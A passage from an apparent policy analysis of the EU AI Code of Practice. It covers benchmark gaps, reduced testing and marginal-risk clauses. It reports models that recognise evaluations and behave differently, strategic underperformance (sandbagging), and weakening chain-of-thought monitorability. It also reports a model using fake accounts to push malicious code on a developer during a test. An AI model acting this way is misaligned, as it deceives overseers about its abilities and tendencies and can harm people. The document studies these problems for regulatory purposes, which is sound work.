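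The study does not show that companies fail to test for these dangers, because Prandi and colleagues left out specialised tests such as SecureBio, a biology benchmark they found in the documentation of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The sorting also looks rough in places. Hallucination and reliability take up almost 93% of the relevant questions, which is odd because one of the six benchmarks, with 30% of all the questions, is designed to reveal social bias. Prandi and colleagues conclude only that public benchmarks are insufficient "on their own". This matters most for quick automated tests and for comparisons between models, where a company may be tempted to use whatever benchmarks it already runs.

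### Models that suspect a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. At the end of 2025, sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, was mostly a theoretical concern. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had found that models could underperform strategically when prompted to, but had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

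Models have since become much better at noticing tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) recounts that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The technical paper behind the findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

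The 96% figure measures how often the model thought about being tested, not how often this changed its behavior. Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring that effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that investigators examined the model's internal workings, and a judge then scored each transcript out of 10 for whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

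Models may behave better when they are being watched. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code on a real developer during an AISI test, and that newer models then behaved better in similar tests. It also reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

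A study by OpenAI researchers found an effect in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar real cases from anonymised logs of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones.

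The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input, presumably because they mistook the warning for such an instruction. The study matched test cases with real ones only approximately, and its sample of six models is small. Still, it shows that a company cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that true risk is always higher than measured risk.

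Test awareness worsens the result of the earlier calculation in two ways. If it raises the thorough test's miss rate from 5% to 30%, the thorough test is no better than the light one. Test awareness also makes the errors of different tests less independent, since a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next, so repeating a test or hiring a second evaluator helps less.

Lighter-touch evaluations are probably the most exposed to models detecting that they are being tested. According to Infobae, OpenAI says strong models detect inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain behaviour. Removing these clues takes work that quick automated tests are meant to avoid. Lighter-touch evaluations are also exempt from the part of Appendix 3 that requires techniques against deception. A company that relies on them during training should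 at least check how often its model mentions being tested. It should also tell the AI Office if the model's written reasoning becomes harder to follow, which Measure 7.5 gives as an example of information for the Model Report.

The problem affects some tests more than others. A model that solves a hard hacking task has shown that it can, whatever it thought was happening. A failure is less reliable evidence that the model lacks the ability. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts a model might underperform on a test of dangerous abilities because people told it to or because it chose to. Good behaviour in a test of a model's tendencies is the weakest evidence, because behaving well takes no special ability. Reduced testing is therefore hardest to defend for loss of control, which depends heavily on tendencies.

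### The case against more testing

Critics of the Code would object that this leads to ever more testing. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes the industry group CCIA Europe, which called the final version overly prescriptive and said it would put a heavier burden on companies that signed. A more specific objection is that extra testing of low-risk models finds very little and occupies evaluators who are needed elsewhere.

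The invented numbers support this argument. Replacing the light test with the thorough one catches another 25 of every 100 models that have crossed the tier. If each model has a 1% chance of having crossed it, evaluators would have to upgrade 400 tests to catch one more dangerous model. At a 30% chance, they would have to upgrade about 13. If outside evaluators can carry out 40 thorough evaluations a year, using them on the riskier models would catch three more dangerous models a year, compared with one every ten years if they were used on the low-risk models.

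Thorough tests of low-risk models also produce mostly false alarms. Of 1,000 models that each have a 1% chance of having crossed the tier, the thorough test would flag nearly 10 that had and 99 that had not. Each false alarm could delay a harmless product or block legitimate users.

The argument's weak point is the starting chance, which the company estimates itself. If the company estimates 1% when the true figure is 10%, the chance remaining after a pass on the light test is 3.6%, not the 0.3% it would calculate. The company also cannot use the same quick benchmark both to show that the model is low-risk and to show that it passed. The estimate needs independent support, such as a small amount of training compute or a large gap between the model and a thoroughly tested one.

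The argument about scarce evaluators also gives good reason to exempt similarly safe models from outside evaluation, but little support for letting companies do less testing of their own. Outside evaluators can move from one company's harmless model to another's dangerous one, but if a company cuts its internal testing, the staff and money it frees will probably go to its next product.

### Marginal-risk clauses

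Some companies' frameworks allow a different kind of reduction, which changes how much risk is acceptable. Under a marginal-risk clause, a provider judges its model by how much risk it adds beyond what other models already pose. If criminals can already get the same help from a competitor's model, the provider can argue that its own release adds little risk.

The idea has some merit. Once someone has published the weights of a model that can write dangerous malware, withholding an equally capable one protects few people. A strict provider may also lose customers to a careless one, leaving the public no safer. The Code applies a version of this reasoning to security, waiving the requirement to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

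The added risk can look small for every company while the total is large. Suppose a competitor's model creates a 2% chance per year of a major cyberattack, and a second model of the same ability raises it to 2.2%, because most attackers already have the help they want. The second company can claim to add only 0.2 percentage points. But if the competitor withdrew its model, the second model alone would create almost the whole 2% risk. If both companies use this argument, each can cite the other's model and neither has to reduce the risk. The baseline for measuring added risk can also rise with every release.

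In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only exceptionally and with safeguards. It published an account of the discussion on 3 August, according to Digital Magazin. Summaries of the meeting differ on what the clauses cover. The CADE Project refers only to advancing a model's capabilities. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* says a provider might change its "safety approach" in response to competitors. That could include dropping a safeguard or a test.

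Digital Magazin adds that a provider would have to document which competitor's model it relies on and which checks it still carries out. These conditions are sensible, but they may be partly the magazine's own interpretation. It also reports that the office has not decided how to judge whether a competitor's model is less safe.

A marginal-risk clause resembles the Code's comparison with a safe reference model, since both judge a new model against an existing one. The consequences are very different:

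| | Safe reference model | Marginal-risk clause |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | A model whose risk counts as acceptable | A competitor's model that may be unsafe |
| Information about the other model | "Sufficient visibility" | No requirement in the Code |
| Effect | Fewer duties, mainly for outside scrutiny | More risk may count as acceptable |
| Main limit | The company's own risk tiers still apply | Exceptional circumstances and safeguards, according to the AI Office |

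The clauses also fit poorly with the text of the Code. Under Measure 4.1, a company must determine whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, which most naturally means the model's own risks, whatever competitors do. The company may choose its own criteria, but it must justify how they ensure that the risks are acceptable, and a criterion that loosens whenever a competitor becomes more reckless can hardly ensure that.

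A company that used such a clause honestly would have to test more, because it would need to evaluate the competitor's model as well as its own, usually without access to the version with the fewest safeguards. It would also have to compare the two models' scores, and if both scores are equally noisy, the error in their difference is about 1.4 times the error in either. The AI Office could reasonably limit the argument to dangers that a freely downloadable model already creates, since nobody can withdraw that model. It could also require the company to show by full evaluation that its own model does not materially increase those dangers.
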